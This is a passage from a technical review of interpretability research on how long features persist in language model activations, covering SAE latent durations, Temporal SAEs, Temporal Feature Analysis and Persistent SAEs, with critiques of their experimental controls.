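They trained a five-layer transformer on this language until its predictions were almost as good as possible. Then they fitted each activation as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree, 32 visible and 31 hidden. A hidden variable correlates with the symbols it produces, so an ordinary probe can partly predict it from an activation that represents only those symbols. Fitting all the symbols together avoids this problem because it attributes to each variable only what the other symbols don't explain.

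The fit shows variables turning on and fading token by token. In layer 3, the variable that governs tokens 1–4 explains 99% of the activation's variance at token 4, when the model has first seen all four tokens. It explains 70%, 36% and 16% at tokens 5, 6 and 7, and less than 1% at token 8, where the variable for all of tokens 1–8 is complete and explains 83%. The model thus keeps a variable past the last token it governs, until the model can combine that variable with its neighbour into a larger unit. Because the variable fades gradually, a latent for it would appear to last two, three or four tokens, depending on the threshold.

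This pattern predicts the shape of the autocorrelation measured from token 31. At that token, the completed variables that matter for predicting the final token are those for tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. The model can't determine the variable for tokens 17–24 before token 24, so that variable can contribute to the autocorrelation only up to lag 7. The variable for tokens 25–28 can contribute up to lag 3, and the one for tokens 29–30 only at lag 1. The autocorrelation should therefore drop after lags 1, 3 and 7. It does in layers 3 and 4, and in layer 4 it falls by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

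Cagnetta and Acevedo state that the predicted codes account for 55–95% of layer 4's autocorrelation up to a lag of 7 tokens. Their breakdown suggests that this range includes the contributions of all the symbols in the fit. The three variables alone account for 74–83% at lags 4–7 but only 32–52% at lags 1–3. Most of the unexplained part at short lags depends on combinations of symbols, which a sum of separate contributions can't describe.

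Autocorrelation builds up through layer 3, but over lags 1–7 it is two to four times smaller in layer 4, so the results don't support a steady increase with depth. In layer 5, most of the long-lasting variables are gone, and the activations mainly represent what comes next. The fit no longer reproduces the autocorrelation in that layer, where its prediction at lag 1 is 2.6 times the measured value. These results come from one artificial grammar and one training run.

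Before training, the same network's autocorrelation was already positive at every lag and grew with depth, from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Attention in an untrained model spreads almost evenly over earlier tokens, so each layer adds nearly the same average to neighbouring activations. Training removed this component, but its presence before training shows that autocorrelation can grow with depth without any abstract features. Cagnetta and Acevedo give no untrained baseline for the language models they studied next.

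### Persistence and depth in language models

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured autocorrelation and the persistence of SAE latents in five open models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). They used text from the Pile and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The SAEs for the Gemma models use JumpReLU, and the others use TopK.

In all five models, integrated autocorrelation and median persistence increase with depth. Persistence rises mainly in the first half of the network and levels off or falls slightly in the last quarter. Across the layers of each model, the correlation between integrated autocorrelation and mean persistence ranges from 0.59 to 0.92, and the correlation with median persistence ranges from 0.50 to 0.93.

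These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate across layers, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so they are not independent observations. Cagnetta and Acevedo used every second layer, so each correlation for the 12-layer Pythia-160M is based on only about six points.

The comparison is more informative with the general upward trend removed. At large lags, the autocorrelation in deep layers settles at a constant nonzero level. Shuffling the tokens within a text doesn't change this level, so it doesn't depend on token order. It arises because the mean activation differs between texts. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's mean from its activations and recalculated the integrated autocorrelation.

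The new curve rises through roughly the first half of the network and then stays about level, much like the persistence of the latents. The correlation with persistence also became stronger in most cases. For Gemma 2 2B on the Pile, over all 26 layers, it rose from 0.86 to 0.94. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B, where the correlations with mean persistence were 0.53 and 0.54 after the subtraction. A few latents with very long episodes cause a bump in this model's mean persistence about two thirds of the way through the network.

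Subtracting the mean can remove some of the longest-lasting information. If a text is about volcanoes from beginning to end, for example, that topic is part of the mean. The late layers thus contain more information common to the whole text than the middle layers do, while information that changes within a text stops becoming more persistent about halfway through the layers.

Another weakness of the depth curves for latents is that the 1,000 most active latents are a different set in each layer's dictionary. If feature splitting is more common in the dictionaries for early layers, persistence will appear to grow with depth even if the model's own representations last no longer. The shuffle controls for how often latents fire but not for feature splitting. Autocorrelation doesn't have this problem, so the agreement between the two measures in the first half of the network is more convincing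 than either curve alone.

### Removing persistent latents

To link the two measures more directly, Cagnetta and Acevedo removed individual latents from the activations and checked how much autocorrelation remained. They used the deepest layer with an available SAE and chose 500 long episodes from the 400 most persistent latents. For each episode they took the last token $e$ as the reference and erased the latent's direction from the earlier activations:

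$$\tilde\phi_t = \phi_t - \frac{\phi_t \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d$$

Then they compared the average dot product with $\phi_e$ before and after. The table shows the percentage by which it fell on the Pile.

| Model | One persistent latent | Three persistent latents | All active latents | Control: a brief latent | One persistent latent, reference moved to $e+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
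| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2 | 6.2 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2 | 18.0 | 43.7 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4 | 5.6 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 20.3 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The control is a latent that fired at the start of the episode but did not stay on. Removing it changed almost nothing.

Cagnetta and Acevedo changed the activations after the model had produced them and did not run the model again, so the experiment is closer to an arithmetic check than to a causal test. If $d$ has length one, erasing it lowers the dot product by exactly $(\phi_t \cdot d)(\phi_e \cdot d)$. This reduction is positive whenever both activations have a positive component along the latent's direction, as they normally do while the latent is firing. It is close to zero for a latent that has switched off by token $e$, so the control's near-zero effect is unsurprising. The control latents were also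 weaker. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, on tokens where both latents were active, the control accounted for a median of 0.29% of the activation's squared length and the persistent latent for 1.2%. A brief latent of equal strength would have been a fairer control.

A single SAE latent accounts for 3–12% of the autocorrelation during its episode. Removing all active latents still leaves a third to more than half of the autocorrelation, in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAEs recover at least 70% of the activations' squared length at every layer, so the missing part seems to contain more than its share of lasting information, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because only the autocorrelation is calculated after subtracting a mean. If the missing part does contain more than its share, durations based on latents leave out much of the lasting information.

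The last column gives the result when the reference is the token just after the episode, where the latent no longer fires. Some of the effect remains, consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that the signal outlasts the firing. On the Pile, 10% and 38% of the effect remains in the two Gemma models, compared with 48–69% in the three models with TopK dictionaries. This difference would be expected if TopK latents often go to zero because stronger ones displace them, but the models also differ in other ways, and the gap is smaller on WikiText.

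### Why another readout peaks in the middle layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the highest raw autocorrelation towards the end of the network. They report that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead found the greatest persistence in the intermediate layers, based on the autocorrelation of the dominant concept in a readout called the Jacobian lens.

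The Jacobian lens translates an activation into words that it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$, averaged over pairs of positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns a vector into scores for all vocabulary tokens, gives a ranked list of tokens.

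The two measures can therefore differ without contradicting each other. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens produces mostly noise, so its top word changes from token to token regardless of what the activations do, which lowers the top word's autocorrelation. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the predicted next token, which also changes constantly. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high until those last layers, where the next token replaced them.

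Raw autocorrelation, by contrast, weights every direction by its strength, whether or not it affects the model's words. A late layer can have a strong component that stays the same throughout the text and still have a different top word at every token. The lens measure is also more volatile because it uses only the top word. If "volcano" and "eruption" have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the activation can swap them.

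When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract each text's mean, their curve stops rising around the middle of the network, which removes part of the disagreement. The curve still doesn't fall as sharply as one would expect from a readout that switches to the next token. Calculating the autocorrelation of $J_\ell h_\ell$ before ranking any words would show whether the remaining difference comes from the directions that the lens emphasises or from reducing each activation to a single word.

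## Dictionaries that separate slow from fast information in advance

Some latents in an ordinary SAE stay active for many tokens, but researchers have to measure durations to find them among thousands of brief ones. Two groups have instead built the separation into the dictionary. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve a group of latents for information that changes little from one token to the next. Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and the remainder.

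The idea of looking for slow signals is older than language models. Wiskott and Sejnowski published slow feature analysis in 2002, and Lubana and colleagues cite it as a precedent. In a video, the brightness of one pixel can change with every frame while the object in view stays the same for seconds. Slow feature analysis looks for functions of the input that behave like the object. It seeks a function $g$ whose output $y_t = g(x_t)$ minimises

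$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_{t+1} - y_t)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[y_t] = 0, \;\; \mathbb{E}[y_t^2] = 1$$

Without the two conditions, the best solution would be a constant, which never changes and carries no information. Any method that favours slowness needs a similar safeguard.

### A reserved group of latents

Bhalla and colleagues assume that each activation combines high-level information, such as the subject of the text, with low-level information, such as the grammatical form of the current word. High-level information should be nearly the same at any two tokens of a text, and it should be enough to roughly reconstruct the activation.

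Their Temporal SAE (T-SAE) has about 16,000 latents, of which a fifth are high-level and the rest low-level. It uses BatchTopK with an average of 20 active latents per token. Its loss contains two reconstruction errors:

$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}$ uses only the high-level latents, and $\hat{x}_t$ uses all of them. So the high-level latents must reconstruct as much of the input as possible, and the low-level latents reconstruct what remains. A Matryoshka SAE is a good baseline because it has the same two reconstruction errors.

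A T-SAE adds a contrastive loss on the high-level latents. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that the pairs come from varied texts. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level code at the later token of pair $i$, and $s$ for cosine similarity. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

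plus the same expression with the earlier and later tokens swapped. It amounts to a matching task: given the code at one token, pick out the code of the token before it from $N$ candidates.

Suppose a batch has only two pairs, one from a text about volcanoes and one from a text about tax law. If the volcano code has a similarity of 0.8 with its predecessor and 0.1 with the tax code, its term in the loss is 0.40. The term would be 0.69 if the high-level latents never changed, because both similarities would be 1, and also if the codes were unrelated from token to token, with both similarities at 0.1. The comparison with other texts thus rules out constant latents, as the condition $\mathbb{E}[y_t^2] = 1$ does in slow feature analysis.

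The loss compares only neighbouring tokens, so it does little to make latents stay active for very long. A latent that stays active for ten tokens at a time switches on at one pair in ten at most, and extending that to a hundred tokens would lower the loss only at those few pairs. Training uses two tokens at a time, but the finished encoder takes a single activation as input, like an ordinary SAE.

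### What the smoothness score measures

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To check that the high-level latents change slowly, they took every latent that fires at least once in a text and calculated

$$\max_t \frac{|f_i(x_t) - f_i(x_{t-1})|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

The score is each latent's largest change from one token to the next, relative to how far the activation itself moved, averaged over latents and then over texts. Lower scores mean smoother latents.

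| Dictionary | Pythia: all latents | High-level | Low-level | Gemma: all latents | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.13 | – | – | 0.13 | – | – |

The high-level latents are smoother than the baselines and the low-level latents are rougher, but the dictionary as a whole hardly differs from them. So the contrastive loss seems to sort information into two groups without making the whole code slower.

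The high-level group was expected to come out smoother because the training loss rewards similar codes at adjacent tokens and the score measures differences between adjacent tokens. The result confirms that training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the latents represent slow features of the model.

The score is also a poor measure of duration. If the activation moves by 20 at every step, a latent with readings 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and one with readings 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 both score 0.1, because their largest jump is the same. But the first stays on for at least five tokens, while the second never fires for more than one token in a row. A latent's score can also fall simply because it fires more weakly.

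The size of the advantage depends on the measure. Bhalla and colleagues also compared power at high and low frequencies. With a Fourier transform, the ratios for the high-level latents were nearly equal, at 0.75 for the T-SAE and 0.77 for the Matryoshka SAE. With a wavelet method, they were 3.85 and 7.94. Counting firing episodes in the two groups would be a more direct test.

The score looks even odder in one variant, which replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on the squared difference between adjacent codes. On Pythia, the score of the high-level latents rose by 0.07, to about 0.16, making them rougher than the Matryoshka baseline. Perhaps the easiest way to reduce such a penalty is to keep the high-level group nearly inactive on most tokens, which makes its rare firings large jumps.

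The T-SAE is nearly as accurate as the two baselines. It explains 94% of the variance on Pythia, where both baselines explain 95%, and 75% on Gemma, where they explain 75% and 76%. Automatic labels fit its latents about as well as they fit the baselines' latents.

### Subject, text and grammar

Probing is a better test because it uses labels that played no part in training. Bhalla and colleagues ran questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, through the models. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the latents at individual tokens to predict the question's subject area, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents, and others could use all of them.

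T-SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on subject area and on question identity, and lost little or nothing on part of speech. The pattern was the same for both models and for two other text collections. Bhalla and colleagues plot these accuracies instead of listing them, but they do list how the accuracy of five-latent probes on Pythia changed when they altered the T-SAE:

| Change to the T-SAE | Subject area | Which question | Part of speech |
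|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty on change replaces the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Partner token comes from anywhere in the preceding 24 tokens | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents are high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents are high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Recognising which question a token came from is very close to the matching task in the contrastive loss, so a gain of ten percentage points there is not surprising. The seven points on subject area are more informative. Nothing in the loss pulls two different biology questions together, and if both land in the same batch, the loss pushes them apart. (This assumes that the probe's test tokens come from questions it was not trained on. Otherwise, a latent that identifies a question also gives away its subject.)

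Choosing the partner from further back made the latents much better at identifying the text and slightly worse at identifying its subject. Longer-lasting latents may therefore just encode what is peculiar to one text, such as its format or recurring names, and are not necessarily more meaningful.

The two groups also separate information less cleanly than their names suggest. When Bhalla and colleagues probed each group separately, the high-level latents predicted subject area and question identity better, but both groups predicted part of speech about equally well. They attribute this to the nested training. The high-level group must reconstruct each activation as well as possible by itself, and a good reconstruction has to include the current word. This works against the contrastive loss, which favours leaving the current word out.

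Bhalla and colleagues also tested steering, which is further removed from the training objective. They strengthened 30 latents, one at a time, while Gemma-2-2B wrote text, and another language model graded whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. T-SAE latents gave a better trade-off between the two than Matryoshka latents did, and they worked over a wider range of strengths. At high strengths, Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat tokens. Bhalla and colleagues credit the high-level latents, which suit steering because it keeps a direction active over a whole text. But if the latents are numbered as in their formulas, at least seven of those they used are low-level, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of slowness.

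### Latents that kept firing after the subject changed

To see when latents switch on and off, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts into one sequence: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and an algebra question. They plotted the eight T-SAE latents that were most active over the whole sequence. These mostly switched on or off near the boundaries between texts and changed little in between. The top latents of the baseline SAEs either flickered or stayed on throughout.

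However, some T-SAE latents kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may retain information about the earlier text and that the T-SAE detects it.

The encoder has no memory, so anything that keeps a latent on must be present in the activation at that token. Attention may have copied it there from the earlier passage, as they suggest, but the later passage could also produce the same direction by itself. This is quite plausible for a latent with a label as broad as "Historical literature and academic writing". A language model wrote the labels from a sample of texts, so the real trigger may be broader still. Choosing the latents that are most active over the whole sequence also favours those that respond to several of the passages.

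Training may add to the effect. The contrastive loss favours latents that stay on through tokens where the evidence for a topic is weak, and an encoder can keep them on by responding to fainter traces of the topic's direction. Just after a join, such traces could remain from the previous text. They would really be present in the model's activations, but the T-SAE would show them more strongly than an ordinary SAE does.

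Running the later passage through the model alone would separate these explanations. If the latent still fires, the passage itself triggers it. Otherwise, the earlier text was responsible, and one could then measure how many tokens its effect lasts.

### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method of Lubana and colleagues, separates information by whether it can be predicted from the context. This split does not always match the one between slow and fast information. In the sequence "yes, no, yes, no", the next word is easy to predict but different every time, while a new topic may last for pages even though nothing before it made it predictable. The ICLR version of their paper also calls the method "Temporal SAE", although it works quite differently from the T-SAE.

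The method processes token $t$ in three steps.

1. A linear map followed by a ReLU turns the current activation and all earlier ones into codes.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones, gives each earlier token a weight, and combines their codes accordingly. The result is the predictable code, $z^p_t$.
3. The method subtracts the predictable part $D z^p_t$ from the activation and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK, like an ordinary SAE. This gives the novel code:

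$$z^n_t = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z^p_t)\big)$$

Both codes use the same decoder matrix $D$, and training fits everything together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t - D(z^p_t + z^n_t)\|^2 + \lambda R(z^n_t)\Big)$$

"Predictable" is a slightly loose term for $z^p_t$. Its content comes from earlier tokens, but the current activation determines how much weight each one gets. If the word "magma" appears a second time, the attention layer can look up its first appearance and reuse that code. The word's identity then counts as predictable, even if the context did not make "magma" likely to come next.

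The sparsity requirement and the assumption of independence over time now apply only to the novel code. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the novel parts may not be independent either. For example, a tokenizer may break the name of an unfamiliar volcano into four pieces. Each piece adds new information, but the pieces are related, and a single attention layer that averages earlier codes can hardly predict the later pieces from the first. Assuming the same distribution at every token is also questionable, because a word that opens a new scene adds more new information than "the".

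The predictable code has no limit on its active latents, so it is dense. Lubana and colleagues found that about 2,000 elements of their Gemma dictionary contributed to it, while a largely separate set of about 8,000 made up the novel code. Within a text, the predictable code varies along only 20 to 30 effective dimensions, compared with roughly 400 for the novel code. But each of those dimensions mixes many latents, so comparing the predictable codes of two tokens is much easier than interpreting any one latent. Lubana and colleagues show automatic labels, such as "Optimism" and "Slang", only for novel latents.

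This limits what we can learn about duration from the method. In the volcano sentence, the topic would probably appear in the novel code at "Volcanoes" and then move into the predictable code, where no single latent represents it. A novel latent would fire when the topic arrived, but it could stop firing while the topic was still present. The analyser also reads earlier activations directly, which a T-SAE can't do, so a topic in the predictable code at token 50 may have come from the activation at token 10. The reconstruction loss discourages the analyser from adding anything that isn't in the activation at token 50, but doesn't rule this out.

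### Most of the norm, little of the variance

Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how much each part of Temporal Feature Analysis contributes and compares the whole method with the BatchTopK SAE, the best of the SAEs.

| Text | Error: Temporal Feature Analysis | Error: BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained: Temporal Feature Analysis | Variance explained: BatchTopK SAE | Predictable part: share of norm | Predictable part: variance explained | Novel part: variance explained |
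|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 74% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Reconstruction is about equally accurate whether or not the activation is divided. However, the predictable code can use any number of latents, so the comparison is not at equal sparsity.

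The predictable part makes up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's norm (its length as a vector) but explains only 11–17% of the variance. Both can be true because a component that never changes adds to the norm but not to the variance. Suppose an activation's value along some direction alternates between 9 and 11. If the predictable part is always 10 and the novel part is −1 or +1, the predictable part has about 91% of the norm and explains none of the variance.

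Lubana and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a slow signal dominates the average reconstruction, while variance reflects changes. But part of the predictable norm may not come from context. Activations from all texts share a large common component, and the formulas for Temporal Feature Analysis include no bias term to absorb it, so the dense predictable code may absorb it instead. Subtracting the mean activation before training would show how much of the 74–81% remains.

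They also describe the share of about 80% as in line with their earlier finding that the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance. The two figures measure different things, because the earlier one is a share of variance after subtracting a mean. The corresponding figure here is at most 17%. When they trained the predictable part without a novel part, it explained 29–40% of the variance. So the context can supply more of the variance than joint training assigns to it, but this attention layer explains far less than 80%.

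The split between the two parts depends on the course of training as well as on the design, because the loss measures only their combined error and many different splits give the same sum. Early in training, the novel code provided most of the reconstruction, and later the predictable code did. In many runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the novel code then suddenly became dominant again, leaving the predictable code useless. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK solved the problem. Lubana and colleagues suggest a more principled remedy, giving each part its own reconstruction error. Bhalla and colleagues already do something similar by requiring the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.

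### Is the predictable code slow?

The clearest numerical result comes from using CKA to compare codes with the slow and fast parts of story activations. Lubana and colleagues put the boundary at about a tenth of the highest possible frequency, so the slow part consists of variations that take roughly 20 tokens or more per cycle. The predictable code scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part, and the novel code showed the reverse pattern. Ordinary SAEs scored only 0.35–0.37 against the slow part.

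Here too, the design makes the result more likely, because the predictable code is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and averaging smooths almost any signal. An untrained running average of the preceding activations might also score well against the slow part. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 0.75 comes from what the attention layer learned.

Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. Putting the fast information in a separate novel part also seems to help. The version trained without that part uses the same kind of attention, but its codes traced more tangled paths through the stories and followed the events less clearly.

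Lubana and colleagues also reduced the codes to three dimensions and measured how much each path winds (its tortuosity). For one story, tortuosity was 2.8 for the predictable code, 87 for a TopK SAE, 109 for a ReLU SAE and 1,069 for a BatchTopK SAE. The model's own activations scored 77, so the TopK and ReLU paths wind only somewhat more than the path of the activations. The predictable code's smooth path therefore belongs to one component of the activations, and an SAE that reproduces whole activations faithfully would not show it.

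The pattern was similar in chat conversations with a version of Gemma tuned for dialogue, although the dictionaries were trained on the untuned model. The predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and moved smoothly through each turn. Its tortuosity was about 2, compared with 25–30 for the SAEs and the novel code.

### Events in stories

Apart from a task based on random walks over a graph of words, the main tests of meaning use texts that Lubana and colleagues generated for the purpose. (*Crosscoding Through Time* later compared several temporal dictionaries on a common set of tasks.)

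For the first of these tests, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories, mostly under 150 tokens long, with abrupt changes of event. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens her laptop and writes a Python program. GPT-5 also marked where each event begins and ends, and Lubana and colleagues checked that the boundaries looked sensible. They subtracted the mean code to remove what all tokens had in common, then calculated the cosine similarity between the codes of every pair of tokens. If the codes represent events, tokens from the same event should have more similar codes than tokens from different events.

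In the predictable code, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events, and a map of all pairs showed distinct blocks that lined up with the events. In the novel code and the SAE codes, similarity between tokens was generally low. In stories from another collection, clustering the SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word, so one "and" was grouped with another "and" from a different part of the story.

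Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together in the text than two tokens from different events, and any code that drifts slowly will be more similar at short distances. A running average would therefore partly pass the test without representing events. The sharp blocks are harder to explain this way, because drift alone would make similarity decline gradually. Comparing pairs of tokens that are the same distance apart, some with an event boundary between them and some without, could separate the effect of event boundaries from that of distance.

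The boundaries in these stories are also unusually easy to find. A switch from prose to Python changes the vocabulary, punctuation and format at once. Transitions between events in most fiction are much less marked, and it is unclear whether the dictionary's predictable code would still form blocks there.

Lubana and colleagues also added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise increased, the small blocks in the predictable code merged into larger ones, which they take as a sign that the code represents events at several scales. With enough noise, the SAEs explained almost none of the variance. The predictable code averages over many tokens, which partly cancels out independent noise at each token, so it should be somewhat robust to this noise whatever it represents.

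### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation, which a later word rules out. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" as the subject. When they reach "the boat", they find no verb and have to start again. "The old" means old people, and "man" is a verb meaning to crew a ship.

GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and a control version of each that removes the ambiguity. Some controls change a word ("The sailors man the boat"), and others add punctuation ("The old train, the young fight"). Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes separately over the subject, the verb and the object of each sentence, then compared the averages. They expected a good code to show similar relations in both versions, with the verb closer to the object than to the subject.

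The predictable code gave nearly the same similarities for garden-path sentences and controls, while the similarities for the novel code and the SAEs differed greatly. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the tokens of individual sentences, the SAE codes suggested the misleading reading, and the predictable code grouped "man" with "the boat". They conclude that Temporal Feature Analysis recovers the correct parse.

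The causal mask prevents "the boat" from changing the code at "man", which limits what "recovers" can mean here. Lubana and colleagues designed the test with this in mind, assuming that the model has to keep both readings open until the object appears. If the model does settle on the correct reading, the evidence must be in the tokens that follow.

A code that changes slowly and ignores grammar could also produce these results. It would give similar values for both versions, because the two sentences are nearly identical. It could place the verb closer to the object than to the subject if the subject opens the sentence. The subject's predictable code would then have almost no earlier tokens to draw on, while the codes for the verb and the object would both draw on the subject.

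Most of the controls can't rule this out, because "The sailors man the boat" has the same structure as the correct reading of "The old man the boat". A stronger control would begin with the same words but have a different structure, such as "The old man rowed the boat". The model's activations for "The old man" are the same in both sentences. If the predictable code reflects grammar, "the boat" should be closer to "man" when "man" is the verb than when it is part of the subject.

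## Dictionaries that learn how long a feature lasts or read several tokens

T-SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both fix in advance where slow or predictable information goes. Luo and colleagues instead give each latent its own memory, whose duration is learned in training. Other researchers have changed the dictionary's input. A temporal crosscoder reconstructs several neighbouring tokens together, and a turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the average of a stretch of text.

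### A memory for each latent

A Persistent SAE starts out like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. At token $t$, its encoder reads one activation and produces a sparse code $a^{(t)}$. The decoder doesn't use this code directly. It reads a state $h^{(t)}$, which combines the code with the state from the previous token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The state is zero at the start of every training sequence. Each latent $j$ has its own learned persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999. At $\lambda_j = 0$ the latent has no memory and works as it would in an ordinary SAE. The factor $(1-\lambda_j)$ keeps the state from growing without limit. For example, if a latent fires at a steady 10, its state approaches 10 whatever its coefficient.

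Suppose a latent fires once at strength 10 and does not fire again. With $\lambda = 0.9$, its state is 1.0 at that token, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 at the one after. The state halves after $n$ tokens, where $0.9^n = 0.5$, so $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.9$, or about 6.6.

| Coefficient | State when the latent fires at 10 | State one token later | Tokens until the state halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
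| 0.44 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 693 |

The memory delays a latent's onset as much as its end. If the latent with $\lambda = 0.9$ begins to fire steadily at 10, its state first passes 5 at the seventh token. In exact arithmetic, a state that has once been positive never returns to zero, so it is no longer useful to call a latent active whenever its state is above zero. One has to count firing episodes on the code $a$ or choose a cut-off for the state.

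Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens. A latent at the cap of 0.999 loses only 23% of its state over that distance, so most of its decay would happen beyond the training length, and a memory that long would be largely an extrapolation from the training data.

### Most of the memories are very short

Few latents have coefficients near the cap. On Pythia-160M, the median is about 0.13 and the 95th percentile is about 0.44, so at least 95% of latents carry less than half of their state over to the next token.

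This result is stable. Starting all coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 led to almost the same final values. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. When all latents had to share a single coefficient, it settled at 0.04, which is close to no memory.

Even the latents that Luo and colleagues call slow, the 1% with the highest coefficients, mostly seem to forget quickly. Their examples from Gemma-2-2B include a latent for cosmology with a coefficient of 0.92 and one for self-acceptance in personal stories with 0.77, so their states halve in about eight and three tokens. The examples from Pythia-160M range from 0.37 to 0.70. (Three of those five are below the 95th percentile given for the same model, so either the examples come from a different training run or they don't belong to the slowest 1%.)

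Larger models have larger coefficients. The median rises from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for Pythia-12B, and its rank correlation with model size is 0.93 across ten models. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may use more features to track long-range dependencies, but they haven't tested this. All ten dictionaries had 16,384 latents and a limit of 20 new ones per token, which is more restrictive for a model with wider activations. Readings carried forward from earlier tokens don't count toward that limit, so a dictionary with too few latents may learn to carry readings forward for longer simply because this leaves more of the 20 for other information.

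There is good evidence that the coefficients reflect something in the model. Luo and colleagues sorted the latents into five groups by coefficient. For each group, they calculated $R_j(\tau)$, the share of a latent's excess signal that remains after $\tau$ tokens. Groups with higher coefficients kept more of their signal. Averaging can't produce this result by itself, because $R_j$ is calculated from the model's activations, not the dictionary's state.

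The two measures give very different durations, though. $R_j$ is still above zero after 512 tokens for a typical latent, while the typical memory is gone after one or two. They can differ because, if attention brings a topic to every token, the encoder can detect it afresh each time and a memory adds nothing. A high $\lambda_j$ helps when a feature's signal outlasts the latent's firing, or when the memory saves the latent from firing again. So $\lambda_j$ is useful for ranking latents from fast to slow, but it doesn't measure how long a feature stays in the model.

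### What the memory adds

The Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, explaining 93.3% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 72.5% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 93.1% and 72.9%. But its decoder uses many more values, with about 480 non-zero entries in the state on Pythia and 560 on Gemma. With only the 20 largest entries per token, it explains 92.1% and 68.9%, slightly less than a BatchTopK SAE under the same restriction (92.9% and 71.7%).

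We could have expected this from the earlier finding that past latents remove less than 1% of an ordinary SAE's error. In that test, each past latent could add only its own direction. Luo and colleagues also tried a broader version in which each latent could add the directions of eight others, so a latent for a word might also add the direction for its topic. Latents with the closest directions helped more than latents that tend to fire near each other, which Luo and colleagues had expected to be the most useful. The latents that fire near each other gave only a small gain over random latents with equally similar directions. So the past's contribution to reconstruction lies mostly along each latent's own direction, where a single coefficient per latent can use it.

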